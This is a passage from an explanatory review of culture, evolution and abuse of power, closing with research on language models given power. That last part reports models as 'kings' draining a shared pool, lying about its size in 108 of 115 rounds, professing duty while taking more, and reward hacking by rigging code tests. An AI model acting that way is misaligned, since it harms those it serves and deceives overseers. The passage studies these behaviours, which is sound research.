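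Gu, Sun and Zhou (2021), in *Cultural Origin and Minority Shareholder Expropriation*, also found less expropriation where historical Confucian influence was stronger. Part of the effect came from better financial reporting, which makes it harder to hide a loan to the owner, and higher dividends, which leave less cash in the company to take. A Confucian past may therefore protect small shareholders partly by encouraging checks on the powerful that work even when an owner feels no duty.

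Research on officials gives more support to explanations based on personal values. Nian, Shen and Zhou (2025), in *Culture and Bureaucratic Behavior*, found less corruption in Chinese governments led by mayors whose ancestors had more exposure to Confucian ideals of virtuous leadership. They argue that Confucian background did not affect who became a mayor or where, so the result can't be explained by less corrupt places getting more mayors with that background. They also found no evidence that changes in formal institutions, education or government revenue explained it.

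This is the best field evidence that a learned idea of what leaders owe people can reduce abuse of power. It's indirect, though, because a mayor whose ancestors lived near an academy may have inherited respect for learning, close family ties or a fear of disgrace, along with or instead of a belief that power is a duty. The result for chief executives may differ because the measure was cruder, since people from one town can have very different family backgrounds. Or perhaps the ideal of the virtuous ruler affects mayors more because it was always about governing.

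### Accepting hierarchy and excusing dishonesty

In the Confucian tradition, people at the top of a hierarchy should behave well, but people should also accept the hierarchy itself, and this acceptance may make corruption worse. D'Ottone, Travaglino and colleagues (2025), in *When Confidence in Institutions Backfires*, surveyed 2,088 people in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea, Chile and the United States. They asked whether people in lower positions should avoid disagreeing with those above them, and whether acts such as cheating on taxes or accepting a bribe were ever justifiable.

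People who accepted hierarchy more were more willing to excuse dishonesty (a correlation of 0.38). Trust in institutions such as the police and parliament was associated with stricter views of dishonesty among those who accepted hierarchy least, but with more lenient views among those who accepted it most. D'Ottone and colleagues suggest that people who accept hierarchy most see the authorities as entitled to privileges, and so adopt the corrupt norms they expect the authorities to follow.

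Careless answers could also explain the result. High numbers meant accepting hierarchy on one set of questions, trusting institutions on another and excusing dishonesty on the third, so someone who rushed through the survey ticking high numbers would seem to do all three. Most people rejected dishonesty strongly, so a fairly small number of careless answers could affect the result. The survey measured opinions about dishonesty rather than dishonest acts.

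It is hard to separate culture from institutions when comparing countries. Jetter and Parmeter (2018) conclude that institutions and education matter and culture does not. The corruption scores that Fisman and Miguel used give some reason to take this seriously. Singapore and China share a Confucian tradition, but in 1998 Singapore was among the least corrupt countries in the world, while China was slightly worse than average. Their shared tradition can't explain that gap. Differences in how likely officials are to be caught are an obvious possible explanation, especially given what happened when New York started taking away license plates.

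*The Culture and Institutions of Confucianism* (Jia and Kung, 2025) warns against using Confucianism to explain whatever happened in China, because it is an abstract tradition with many parts that people have probably interpreted differently at different times. A government can also talk about duty because it has a problem with corruption. *Xi Jinping's Corruption Quagmire* (Wedeman, 2025) recounts that in 2017, five years into a huge campaign against corruption, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party that the fight "remains grave and complex".

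### Duty to whom?

Even a sincere sense of duty can lead to corruption if the duty is to the wrong people. Imagine a customs officer whose brother has died, leaving three children. His relatives expect him to pay for the children's schooling, which he can't afford on his salary, so he takes bribes from importers. He does it for the children, and his family might think less of him if he refused. On a questionnaire, he could honestly answer that power is for helping others.

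Confucius discusses a conflict of this kind in the *Analects*. A duke boasts that a man in his country was so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own country, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is what it means to be upright. The passage puts a duty to one's father above a duty to the sheep's owner. It doesn't settle what the tradition requires of officials, since many Confucians have also demanded honesty from them.

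Gu, Liang and Zhang describe Chinese society using an idea from the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who pictured each person at the centre of circles of personal ties. If obligations get weaker towards the outer circles, an official may feel that he owes a great deal to his relatives and old classmates but very little to taxpayers he'll never meet. According to several studies cited in the review *Culture and Business*, loyalty to the in-group encourages corruption by motivating people to form cosy relationships. Elected leaders in Uganda seem to have made a similar distinction, since they were more generous than appointed leaders only to members of their own association.

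A narrow duty is less of a problem when it covers the people who could be harmed. That might be why Confucian influence seems to restrain company owners, who have to deal with local workers, suppliers and investors for years. People can also think of the public as their own group. A customs officer who thinks this way would see the importers' bribes as theft from his own group, and he would have to pay for his brother's children some other way.

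To find out which kind of duty officials have in mind, researchers would need to ask them whom their power is for and compare the answers with audits of what they did. The question would have to force a choice, for example between hiring a struggling cousin and hiring a stranger who scored higher on the exam, because officials who would choose differently might both say that power is a responsibility.

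## Evolved drives or learned meanings: evidence from many societies

An official who hires his struggling cousin may be acting on what his culture taught him about duty. He may also be acting on an inclination to favour relatives, which people nearly everywhere share. Most research so far has looked at what people learn about power. The main rival explanation of abuse is that people inherit a desire for rank and power lets them act on it.

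### The case for an evolved drive

The strongest form of the argument is that if high rank gave people's ancestors more food, allies and mates, those who wanted rank would have left more descendants, who would have inherited the desire. *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies* (Garfield, Syme and Hagen, 2020) cites research in which higher-status men had more reproductive success by most measures, regardless of how their society got its food. On the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, one chief had 16 wives and his predecessor had 19.

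Most people who would like to order others around can't, because the others refuse or retaliate. Power removes this obstacle. A foreman who enjoys humiliating people may have to restrain himself until he can dismiss anyone who complains. This would explain why abuse occurs under kings, elected mayors and party secretaries, whatever each of them learned about duty. Unlike greed, it would also explain why some bosses humiliate subordinates when they gain no money or time by it.

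An evolutionary account of power can allow for inherited motives other than a desire to dominate. In *Leadership, Followership, and Evolution*, Van Vugt, Hogan and Kaiser (2008) propose that leading and following evolved because they helped groups move together, keep the peace and compete with other groups. They also think the relationship is inherently ambivalent, because leaders can exploit their followers. On this view, a leader could inherit both a willingness to serve and a temptation to exploit.

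The African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies, which provides some support for the idea that humans inherited a desire for rank. But dominance between the sexes varies among primates. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) compared 121 species and found that males rarely win nearly all their aggressive encounters with females. Females were more dominant in species where they had more control over reproduction. Even if humans did inherit a desire for rank, we can't infer from other primates who will dominate whom.

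### Dominance and prestige

Many evolutionary researchers think that humans have two routes to high rank. Dominance relies on force or the threat of it, while prestige is deference that people give freely. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain how prestige could have evolved:

1. People who copied the most successful members of their group learned better skills.
2. To stay close to these experts and learn more from them, learners flattered them and deferred to them.
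3. Newcomers could then see who received the most deference, and copy that person without having to judge everyone's skill themselves.

The distinction between prestige and dominance matters for abuse because followers can take prestige away. If a respected hunter starts bullying the young men who learn from him, they can learn from somebody else. A dominant leader has less to fear from followers' disapproval. But the protection is incomplete because prestige can turn into power. A hospital that can't afford to lose its best surgeon may let him scream at the nurses.

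Daniel Redhead and colleagues tracked both routes to status in groups of students who started out as strangers. According to Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019), dominance and prestige both brought students status at first. Dominance stopped working within weeks, while prestige brought more status as the semester went on. But students can't usually fire or evict each other, so a dominant student has fewer ways to hold on to rank than a dominant landlord does.

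Followers may also band together to resist or even remove dominant leaders, as Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues report in three studies with a total of 1,246 participants.

*Dominance meets competence* (2026), a recent review, argues that competence recognized by followers is the only route to leadership, rather than one of two. On this account, groups accept a domineering leader when they expect domineering behaviour to be useful to them, for example in settling quarrels, defending resources or facing an outside threat. A village that expects a raid may choose its most frightening man as leader for the same reason it would choose its best navigator for a voyage.

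This could explain why studies disagree about whether dominance works, since its usefulness would vary with the situation. The argument is most persuasive about leaders whom groups choose, and less so about a gang that takes over a village, because the villagers may obey the gang while thinking it does them only harm. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue in *Dominance in Humans* that dominance is important in humans and separate from prestige.

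The two accounts suggest different remedies. If bullies lead because followers want someone fierce, making people feel safer should reduce the demand for bullies. But if bullies can lead against their followers' wishes, followers need a way to remove them.

### Do people everywhere respect the powerful?

If humans inherited a tendency to respect whoever has power, we would expect to find it in most societies. *Examining the connection between position-based power and social status across 70 cultures* (Wąsiel, Górski and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results from the survey of 18,096 people that also forms part of Wąsiel's thesis. Participants thought about people higher in their society's hierarchy, such as managers, judges, police officers and teachers. They rated how much control these people had over citizens' lives, and how far citizens admired them, could rely on them and thought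 they did their jobs well.

Both scales ran from 0 to 4. The table shows how much higher participants rated the status of the powerful for each extra point of power they saw them as having:

| Region | Extra points of status |
|---|---|
| Confucian Asia | 0.28 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.23 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.22 |
| Rest of Asia and Oceania | 0.16 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.13 |
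| Post-Soviet, outside the EU | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Western, including the EU | 0.03 (not significant) |

Even in Confucian Asia, the link between power and status is much too weak to support Bettache and colleagues' description of the two as nearly synonymous in some societies. If people do inherit a tendency to respect power, it seems to be a modest one that culture or experience can cancel. Wasiel and colleagues suggest that Westerners challenge authority more readily, while people in post-Soviet countries learned from authoritarian governments to see the powerful as corrupt.

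The link was stronger in countries where people value harmony over speaking their minds, put more weight on tradition and social order, and live under strict norms. The researchers also expected it to be stronger in countries that people described as more hierarchical, but it wasn't, and people there gave the powerful slightly less status.

Whether the powerful seemed to serve others mattered more than how powerful they seemed. Each extra point of concern for others went with 0.44 more points of status, while each extra point of power went with about 0.20. Concern for others also strengthened the link between power and status, but only slightly. A rough calculation shows how little difference it made:

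| How participants saw the powerful | Extra status for each extra point of power |
|---|---|
| One point more selfish than average | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.20 |
| One point more concerned for others than average | 0.22 |

So people gave the powerful some credit for power alone, even when they considered the powerful selfish. The 0.44 is probably too high, because the questions overlap. Someone who says the powerful take responsibility for citizens' well-being will naturally also say that citizens can rely on them.

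People who saw the powerful as having more control also tended to see them as more selfish (a correlation of 0.48). We would expect this if power lets people act on selfish motives. But people who resent their rulers may exaggerate both how much control those rulers have and how selfish those rulers are.

The survey has other weaknesses. Its measure of status was not very reliable, and the researchers used convenience samples ranging from 28 people in Burkina Faso to 1,903 in Malaysia. All the Japanese and South Korean participants were students. Culture accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how much status people gave the powerful, so answers varied far more within countries than between them.

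Christopher To, Carlos Torelli and two colleagues examined the same link in six studies, but looked at individuals' cultural orientation. According to the University of Illinois's summary, vertical collectivists tend to assume that powerful people also have high status, while horizontal collectivists tend to assume that people with high status also have power. For example, a vertical collectivist may respect a new boss on her first day, and a horizontal collectivist may expect a much-loved athlete to have influence.

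This may help explain a puzzle in the 70-country survey. Torelli says horizontal collectivism is common in parts of Latin America and horizontal collectivists don't automatically respect bosses, yet the survey found power and status linked almost as strongly in Latin America as in Confucian Asia. The survey measured both at the same time, so it can't show whether Latin Americans respect people for being powerful or see them as powerful because others respect them.

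Both projects are about how people see the powerful, not what the powerful want. They are still relevant to abuse of power, because a leader whom people respect for his power alone has less reason to treat them well.

### Keeping would-be rulers in check

Small groups of hunter-gatherers often have no one who can give orders, which seems to be evidence against an inherited drive to dominate. Anthropologists used to explain this mainly by circumstances. For instance, people who frequently move camp can't accumulate much property, so nobody gets rich enough to control the rest.

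Christopher Boehm disagreed in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). He pointed out that equality also exists among settled farmers and herders, and argued that people create it on purpose. In what he called a reverse dominance hierarchy, followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They may kill a man they can't stop any other way. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders, and !Kung communities in southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men.

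*Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes a much gentler method. Lee, an anthropologist living among the !Kung, who now prefer the name Ju/'hoansi, bought them a 1,200-pound ox for Christmas. For days they told him it was a bag of bones and that people would fight over the little meat on it. When a man cut the ox open, the fat was about two inches thick, and everyone except Lee collapsed laughing.

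The !Kung treated their own hunters the same way. A man who had killed a large animal was supposed to say that he had seen almost nothing, and the people who helped him carry it home complained about how thin it was. A hunter named Tomazo explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and other people as his servants, and that some day his pride will make him kill somebody. By insulting his meat, Tomazo said, "we cool his heart and make him gentle."

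Lee realized that he had been an obvious target. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes stopped giving it to people who didn't cooperate.

The hunter whom the !Kung teased was feeding everyone. By the standards of most research on power and duty, he was using what he had for the good of others. The !Kung saw a danger in this, because people who depend on a generous man may end up having to obey him, and they teased him without first finding out whether he felt responsible for them.

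Boehm treats equality as evidence for the drive to dominate, since people wouldn't need to tease or kill would-be rulers if nobody wanted to rule. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the desire to rule evolved, any more than a law against tax evasion shows that people evolved to evade taxes. The !Kung also lived alongside Tswana herders who had a headman, so Tomazo may have learned from them what chiefs are like. And the equality that anthropologists described was mainly among adult men, so men who couldn't boss each other around may still have dominated their wives.

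### Leaders in 59 societies

A few well-known groups can't show what is typical. Garfield and colleagues analysed 1,212 passages about leaders in 59 mostly nonindustrial cultures, checking each passage for 109 features. The table gives the share of cultures in which at least one passage mentioned the feature:

| Feature | Share of cultures |
|---|---|
| Leaders are knowledgeable or intelligent | 81% |
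| Leaders resolve conflicts | 78% |
| Leaders gain material resources | 70% |
| Leaders favour their relatives | 64% |
| Leaders are generous | 61% |
| Leaders can coerce people | 59% |
| Followers gain material resources | 48% |
| Leaders can't coerce people | 37% |
| People fear their leaders | About a third |
| Leaders are fair | 20% |

The researchers called a feature a possible universal if it appeared in at least 60% of cultures and didn't vary much with region, way of life, type of group or the leader's sex. Generosity and favouring relatives both qualified. This suggests that the customs officer who takes bribes to pay for his brother's children is not culturally unusual, and that leaders in many societies have been generous to the group while looking after their own families first.

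Coercion just missed the cutoff, appearing in about 35 cultures compared with 36 for generosity. That difference is too small to show that generosity is part of human nature and coercion isn't. Passages about hunter-gatherers were especially likely to describe leaders as unable to coerce people, which fits Boehm's argument.

The study also complicates the division between dominance and prestige. People respected shamans and other leaders with supposed supernatural powers as experts, but also feared them for their specialized knowledge rather than their physical strength. Trobriand chiefs had the district's best sorcerers at their call and could order one to use magic to kill anyone who offended them.

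These percentages depend on what anthropologists chose to write down, so leaders may have been fair in far more than 20% of cultures. About 88% of the passages described only male leaders and fewer than 3% only female ones, so the study provides little evidence about how women lead.

### What cultural variation can prove

Abuse of power could come from an inherited motive even if culture can change how often it happens. People everywhere get hungry, but some fast for a month each year and others never do. A culture could likewise teach ambitious people to compete by giving feasts, or punish them until they hide their ambition.

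Something that appears in every society isn't necessarily inherited, because societies face similar problems and may find similar solutions. Nearly everyone who stores grain keeps it in a container, but nobody thinks this practice is genetic. Groups everywhere have quarrels, so they may independently discover that it helps to have a respected person settle them.

There is a risk of explaining everything. If hierarchy shows that people want to dominate, and equality shows that other people have stopped them, no society could count against the theory. To test it, we need cases where inherited motives and learned meanings would lead to different results:

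| Case | If motives for rank are inherited | If people learn what power is for |
|---|---|---|
| Children | The motives appear early and look similar everywhere | Children's ideas differ with what adults teach and do |
| Migrants | Moving changes the motives little | Migrants bring old habits, which fade as they or their children learn new ones |
| Sudden gains in power | Many people become more domineering, in every culture | People change in the direction their culture taught them |
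| Less oversight | Abuse rises everywhere | Abuse rises less among those who see power as a duty |

The evidence from children is thin. *A Dual Model of Leadership and Hierarchy* (2019) proposes that dominance and prestige develop along different pathways. *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence* found that adolescents who wanted to lead by dominance tended to have less empathy, while those who wanted prestige tended to have more. But adolescents have had more than a decade to learn from adults, so these differences may be learned. Parents' values differ across the 60 nations that Miyamoto and colleagues compared, but that doesn't show whether children in those nations differ in how they treat weaker children.

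*Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* suggests a third possibility, that mammals may largely learn to dominate by finding out what works. A boy who gets the swing whenever he shoves somebody may keep shoving, even if he has no inherited desire for rank and nobody has taught him that strong children deserve the swing. The study relied on questionnaires that participants completed at one time, so it can't show how anyone learned to dominate.

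The closest evidence on migrants comes from the diplomats in New York, who seem to have brought habits from home but quickly changed them once the city enforced its fines. This doesn't show whether their motive for rank changed, because a diplomat may block a driveway simply to park, without wanting to dominate anybody.

**Sudden gains in power.** The idea of learned meanings has more support here. Cai and colleagues found that power's effect on corruption reversed between cultures, and Kuwabara found a similar reversal for punishment. We wouldn't expect these reversals if power simply released a drive to dominate. But Zhu and colleagues found no significant cultural difference in how temporary power affects helping. All these studies involve small stakes, and an hour in charge of a game may be too short or trivial to bring out a strong desire for rank. A better test would follow people in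 several countries who got lasting power over others by lottery.

Both explanations have some support, since diplomats from some countries took advantage of weak enforcement and those from others didn't. Not all evolutionary theories predict that leaders will exploit people. Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, propose that followers evolved to repay leaders' services with prestige. But Price and Van Vugt (2011) argue that this fair exchange prevails when the two sides have roughly equal bargaining power and leaders can't easily exploit followers. If so, removing oversight would change which inherited motives benefit a leader.

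### Shared motives, different outcomes

The evidence best fits a combination of the two views, in which people everywhere share certain motives, but culture and enforcement affect how they act on them. *Ecology, culture and leadership* argues that cultural and evolutionary explanations of leadership complement each other, and that the conditions a society lives in help shape what its people expect from leaders.

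The shared motives needn't all be selfish. *Social power motives, gendered traits, and aggression in eSports* describes research that separates three motives for seeking influence: to control people, to earn their respect, and to take responsibility for common goals. Followers may also have inherited motives, such as a dislike of being pushed around. A culture that connects power with duty would then strengthen a motive people already have, which is probably easier than creating one.

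A combined view can become flexible enough to fit any result, so it's more useful if it makes predictions that could fail. It implies, for example, that some people will try to dominate others even in societies that teach modesty, as the !Kung expected. It also implies that abuse will rise when penalties disappear, though less where people believe that power is a duty. The case for a strong shared motive would look much weaker if a society left its officials unsupervised for generations and hardly any of them took advantage. The case for learned meanings would also look much weaker if people's beliefs about power made no difference to how they used it once researchers accounted for the chance of punishment.

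This also bears on whether culture explains abuse better than evolved drives do. A motive that people share equally can't explain why officials in one country take more bribes than officials in another. Culture, institutions and wealth are better candidates for explaining that difference. But the motive may still help explain why no country is free of abuse.

None of these studies measured both inherited motives and learned meanings in the same powerful people and compared how well each predicted abuse. The result of such a study might also depend on its setting. For example, differences in ambition may have little effect on who steals when all officials face strict audits, but the same differences could matter a great deal without audits.

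## Whether language models learn what power is for

Language models are an unusual case for the dispute over evolved drives and learned meanings. They had no ancestors who competed for food or mates, but they learned from text written by people whose ancestors did. They are also beginning to get a little power, since a model that approves refunds or draws up a hospital's rota controls things that customers and nurses value. If people learn the purpose of power from their culture, a model might learn it from their writing.

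### How a model picks up ideas about power

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Whenever it predicts badly, the training process slightly adjusts its billions of numbers. To predict well, the model has to pick up associations between ideas. In a new mayor's speech, the words "this office is" often lead to "a trust" or "a responsibility". In a crime novel, a gangster is more likely to say that the town belongs to him. A model that predicts both passages well must have picked up both meanings of power, as a responsibility and as an entitlement.

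Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer they prefer. This teaches it to present a fairly consistent character, usually a helpful assistant, but it can still write the gangster's lines if someone asks.

A good model can almost certainly represent power both as a duty and as a prize. It's much less clear whether a model acts on one of these meanings when it has power itself, and whether it keeps doing so as its power grows.

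### Do models take on a culture?

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of cultural psychology tests in both Chinese and English. In such tests, people judge, for example, whether a group's interests should come before their own, or whether a man was rude because of his character or his situation. GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, reports the same pattern for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

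The most likely explanation is that a question in Chinese draws more on what the model learned from Chinese text. Research on politics supports this. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence what models say about China. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

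Interdependent people can hold different views of what power is for. The eldest son in a family shop and a member of a farming cooperative are both interdependent, but they would make very different bosses. If a model gives interdependent answers in Chinese, its answers about power could still describe it as care for subordinates, a right to their obedience, or both.

*PowerBench* (2026) describes work by Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who found that eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. This is closer to the subject, but a model that approves of a strict ruler may not rule strictly itself.

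It's also uncertain how robust these cultural differences are. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute Lu and colleagues' conclusions. Changing the language also sometimes makes hardly any difference. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret words like "this" and "that", which depend on where the speaker is. Chinese speakers switched easily between their own perspective and someone else's, while English speakers found it harder. But the models answered much the same way in both languages. Across four conditions, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in the main category differed by at most six percentage points between English and Chinese. In both languages the models did worse when they had to take the other person's perspective, which is part of what psychologists mean by other-orientation.

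The developer's location isn't a reliable guide either. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared American and Chinese models. It treated crowded pictures as a sign of the holistic attention that psychologists associate with East Asia, but the American image generator drew more objects than the Chinese one (an average of 11.5 against 8.1). In one writing task, the Chinese model produced far more calm, positive content, as one might expect from research on people. But when asked about an ideal state, it used many more words for excitement than the American model did, the opposite of what one would expect.

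Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a standard survey of national values, which includes questions about power distance. When the prompt didn't specify a culture, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States. When told to answer as people from another country would, seven of the eight gave answers closer to that country's. The models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

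If these results carry over to power, a model's default view may be closer to the American one, whatever language its users speak. But the survey asks about many values at once, and a model that can answer like an average Japanese person on request may only be imitating such a person's answers.

### Models as bosses and kings

The most direct test of models with power is a simulation in Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 and decide how much to take in each of up to 12 rounds. After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Each player earns a third of what they take, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind.

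Borah ran four versions of the game:

- **Equals.** All four players choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, also up to $30.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, up to $30 each. The king can then take everything that's left.
- **King who controls information.** The king also tells the peasants how big the pool is, and can give a false figure.

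The table shows how many of the 12 rounds the pool lasted on average, for six of the eleven models Borah tested:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who controls information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

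Averaged across all eleven models, the share of games that lasted the full 12 rounds fell by about 65% when one player had more power. Each model played only five games in each version, but for several models the difference is too large to attribute to chance. These models are much less capable than today's best, which might do better or worse.

It would be easy to conclude that power makes models selfish. But a selfish king who thought ahead would not destroy the pool. Suppose each peasant takes $15, which leaves $75:

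| King takes | King earns this round | Each peasant earns | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $20 | $20 | $120 |
| $75 | $25 | $5 | Collapsed |

A king who takes everything in the first round earns $25 in total, but he earns $240 over the whole game if he and the peasants each take $15 a round. The kings that ruined the pool therefore harmed their own interests as well as the peasants'. All six models in the table almost always chose the sustainable strategy when Borah asked them about it separately, so they didn't lack the knowledge. GPT-4o-mini decided to take $72 of the $78 left in the pool "to maximise my payoff".

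For the same reason, we can't infer a sense of duty from a king's restraint. In the surviving games that Borah shows, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share only in the last round, as a patient, selfish king would, because there were no later rounds to protect. GPT-4o's peasants also waited until the last round to take more than their share, so this pattern wasn't limited to the player with power.

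The comparison with people has a similar problem. In an earlier experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in the first round and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60, so Borah describes GPT-4o as the closest to human behaviour. But the people played only once, so they gave up money by holding back, while GPT-4o had eleven more rounds in which to benefit from a fuller pool. Borah's figures also imply that the human kings took more than their peasants had left, which is impossible, so some of the figures must be mislabelled.

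GPT-5's results suggest that the king isn't always to blame when the pool collapses. GPT-5 took almost the same share of what its subordinates left as boss (37.3%) and as king (37.5%), yet the pool always survived under the boss and always collapsed under the king. The subordinates' behaviour changed most. GPT-5's workers took more than a fair share about 8% of the time, while its peasants did so 64% of the time. Many of the peasants reasoned that there was no point in cooperating when the king could take everything. As with the Hong Kong managers who shared a fishing ground, a player's power can change what others do before the player uses it.

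### What the models wrote before they chose

Borah had the models explain their reasoning before each choice, and two people classed 360 of these explanations as either prosocial or individualistic. The table shows the percentage they classed as prosocial, with subordinates first and leaders second:

| Model | Boss game | King game | King who controls information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 / 78 | 87 / 90 | 88 / 50 |
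| o3 | 68 / 83 | 62 / 78 | 50 / 14 |
| GPT-5 | 90 / 80 | 35 / 25 | 31 / 0 |

Borah's conclusion that subordinates reason more prosocially than leaders holds for GPT-5, but o3 was more prosocial as a leader in two of the three games, and GPT-4o was slightly more prosocial as a leader in one. Prosocial reasoning dropped sharply in all three models when the king could also control information. Each figure comes from only about ten explanations, so the smaller differences mean little.

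The explanations are also imperfect evidence of why a model acted, because models, like powerful people, can apparently talk about duty without acting on it. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrote about balancing extraction with conservation and then took $60.

When kings could misstate the size of the pool, they did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Most claimed it was smaller than it was. Borah thinks they did this to make the peasants take less and leave more for the king. That may well be right, but the same lie could also protect the pool from the peasants, and a paternalistic ruler might defend the lie on those grounds. The king's role included the power to give a false figure, so the models may also have treated lying as part of the game.

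### Why this doesn't test what power means to a model

Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for two models, because the word "king" might lead a model to act out a story about greedy kings. GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything, and GPT-4o still took about 30% of what was left. So the rules seem to matter more than the label, at least for these two models. However, GPT-4o-mini was already taking 96% as king, so the label had little room to increase the amount it took.

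Neither label gave the models a view of what the position was for. Borah also wrote all the prompts in English and used Western terms, so the simulation can't show whether language or culture matters.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) told a model that it was either a "generous" or an "egoistic" decision maker and had it divide $100 with another player. This changes the character the model plays, whereas a construal experiment would change only the description of the position.

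No published study seems to have done this with a model. It wouldn't be hard, and could go like this:

1. A model divides $100 once with a player who can't refuse, so there is no selfish reason to share.
2. The researchers describe the division as an opportunity, as a responsibility or in neutral terms.
3. They repeat this in English, Japanese, Chinese, Portuguese and Norwegian, and add some questions that have nothing to do with power.
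4. They raise the stakes by letting the model fine the other player, or decide whether anyone can see the accounts.
5. They repeat the whole experiment in a simulated workplace, where the model manages a budget over several weeks and nobody mentions a game.

If models learn different defaults from different languages, the neutral description should have the same effect as the responsibility description in Japanese and the opportunity description in English. If the results are the same in every language, the model probably has one default. The questions that don't involve power would show whether the model is simply more generous in some languages.

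Another useful variation is a game from the altruism research in which the other player receives only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. It helps test for a sense of duty, because a model that shares only when sharing is cheap doesn't have much of one.

Researchers could also adapt the word-association method. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they wouldn't need to time responses. They could compare how much more likely "duty" or "privilege" becomes after a sentence about power than after a similar sentence about paper. Making this comparison before and after the training that shapes the model's character would show where any preference came from.

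### Whether text about AI changes what models do

There is better evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut the models' misalignment score, which measures how often they acted against what people want, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

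This is a stronger design than comparing countries or languages, because the researchers chose what each model read. Psychologists can't run the same experiment on people, since it would require raising several copies of the same child on different stories. But the text was about AI behaviour in general, not about power, and scoring well on a test is easier than behaving well for months while in charge of something valuable.

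The result also raises the possibility that models learn about their own power from the wrong source. A model that presents itself as an AI may draw more on what people have written about AI, much of it fiction about machines taking over, than on what they have written about mayors and managers.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic that comes closer to the idea of construal. The researchers studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw, for example by rigging a test of its code instead of fixing the code. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways. But when the researchers first trained a model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

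The models' cheating had the same practical effect either way, but it implied different things about the kind of system that cheats. If this holds for power, a model that controls a budget might behave quite differently depending on whether its training text presents that control as a prize for the clever or as a job done on other people's behalf. This is an extrapolation, since nobody gave these models different ideas about power.

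### What developers write about an AI's power

Some developers now write long documents about the character they want a model to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe what Anthropic wants from its model Claude and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. They say they use words like "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because they expect a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts.

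One argument for generally preferring good judgment to strict rules when training language models is that narrow training can have broad effects, because each instruction also teaches the model something about what sort of entity it is. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help even when this doesn't benefit the user might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people.

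Claude's constitution comes close to presenting power as entrusted. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom others trust to use judgment, and it says Claude should be a good steward of whatever power people grant it. It also ranks not undermining human oversight above being ethical in general, though it says this doesn't mean blind obedience. If people with legitimate authority tell Claude to stop, it may object but shouldn't resist. The constitution's reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude may have bad values without knowing it, a warning that human officials who believe they are dutiful rarely hear about themselves.

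Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, emphasizes limits more. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that, under the code, AI must always be subordinate to humanity and serve it. Models must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide what they do. If a model delegates work to another AI system, that system must follow rules at least as strict. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) adds that models must treat any violation as a failure, which should discourage them from breaking the rules to finish a task.

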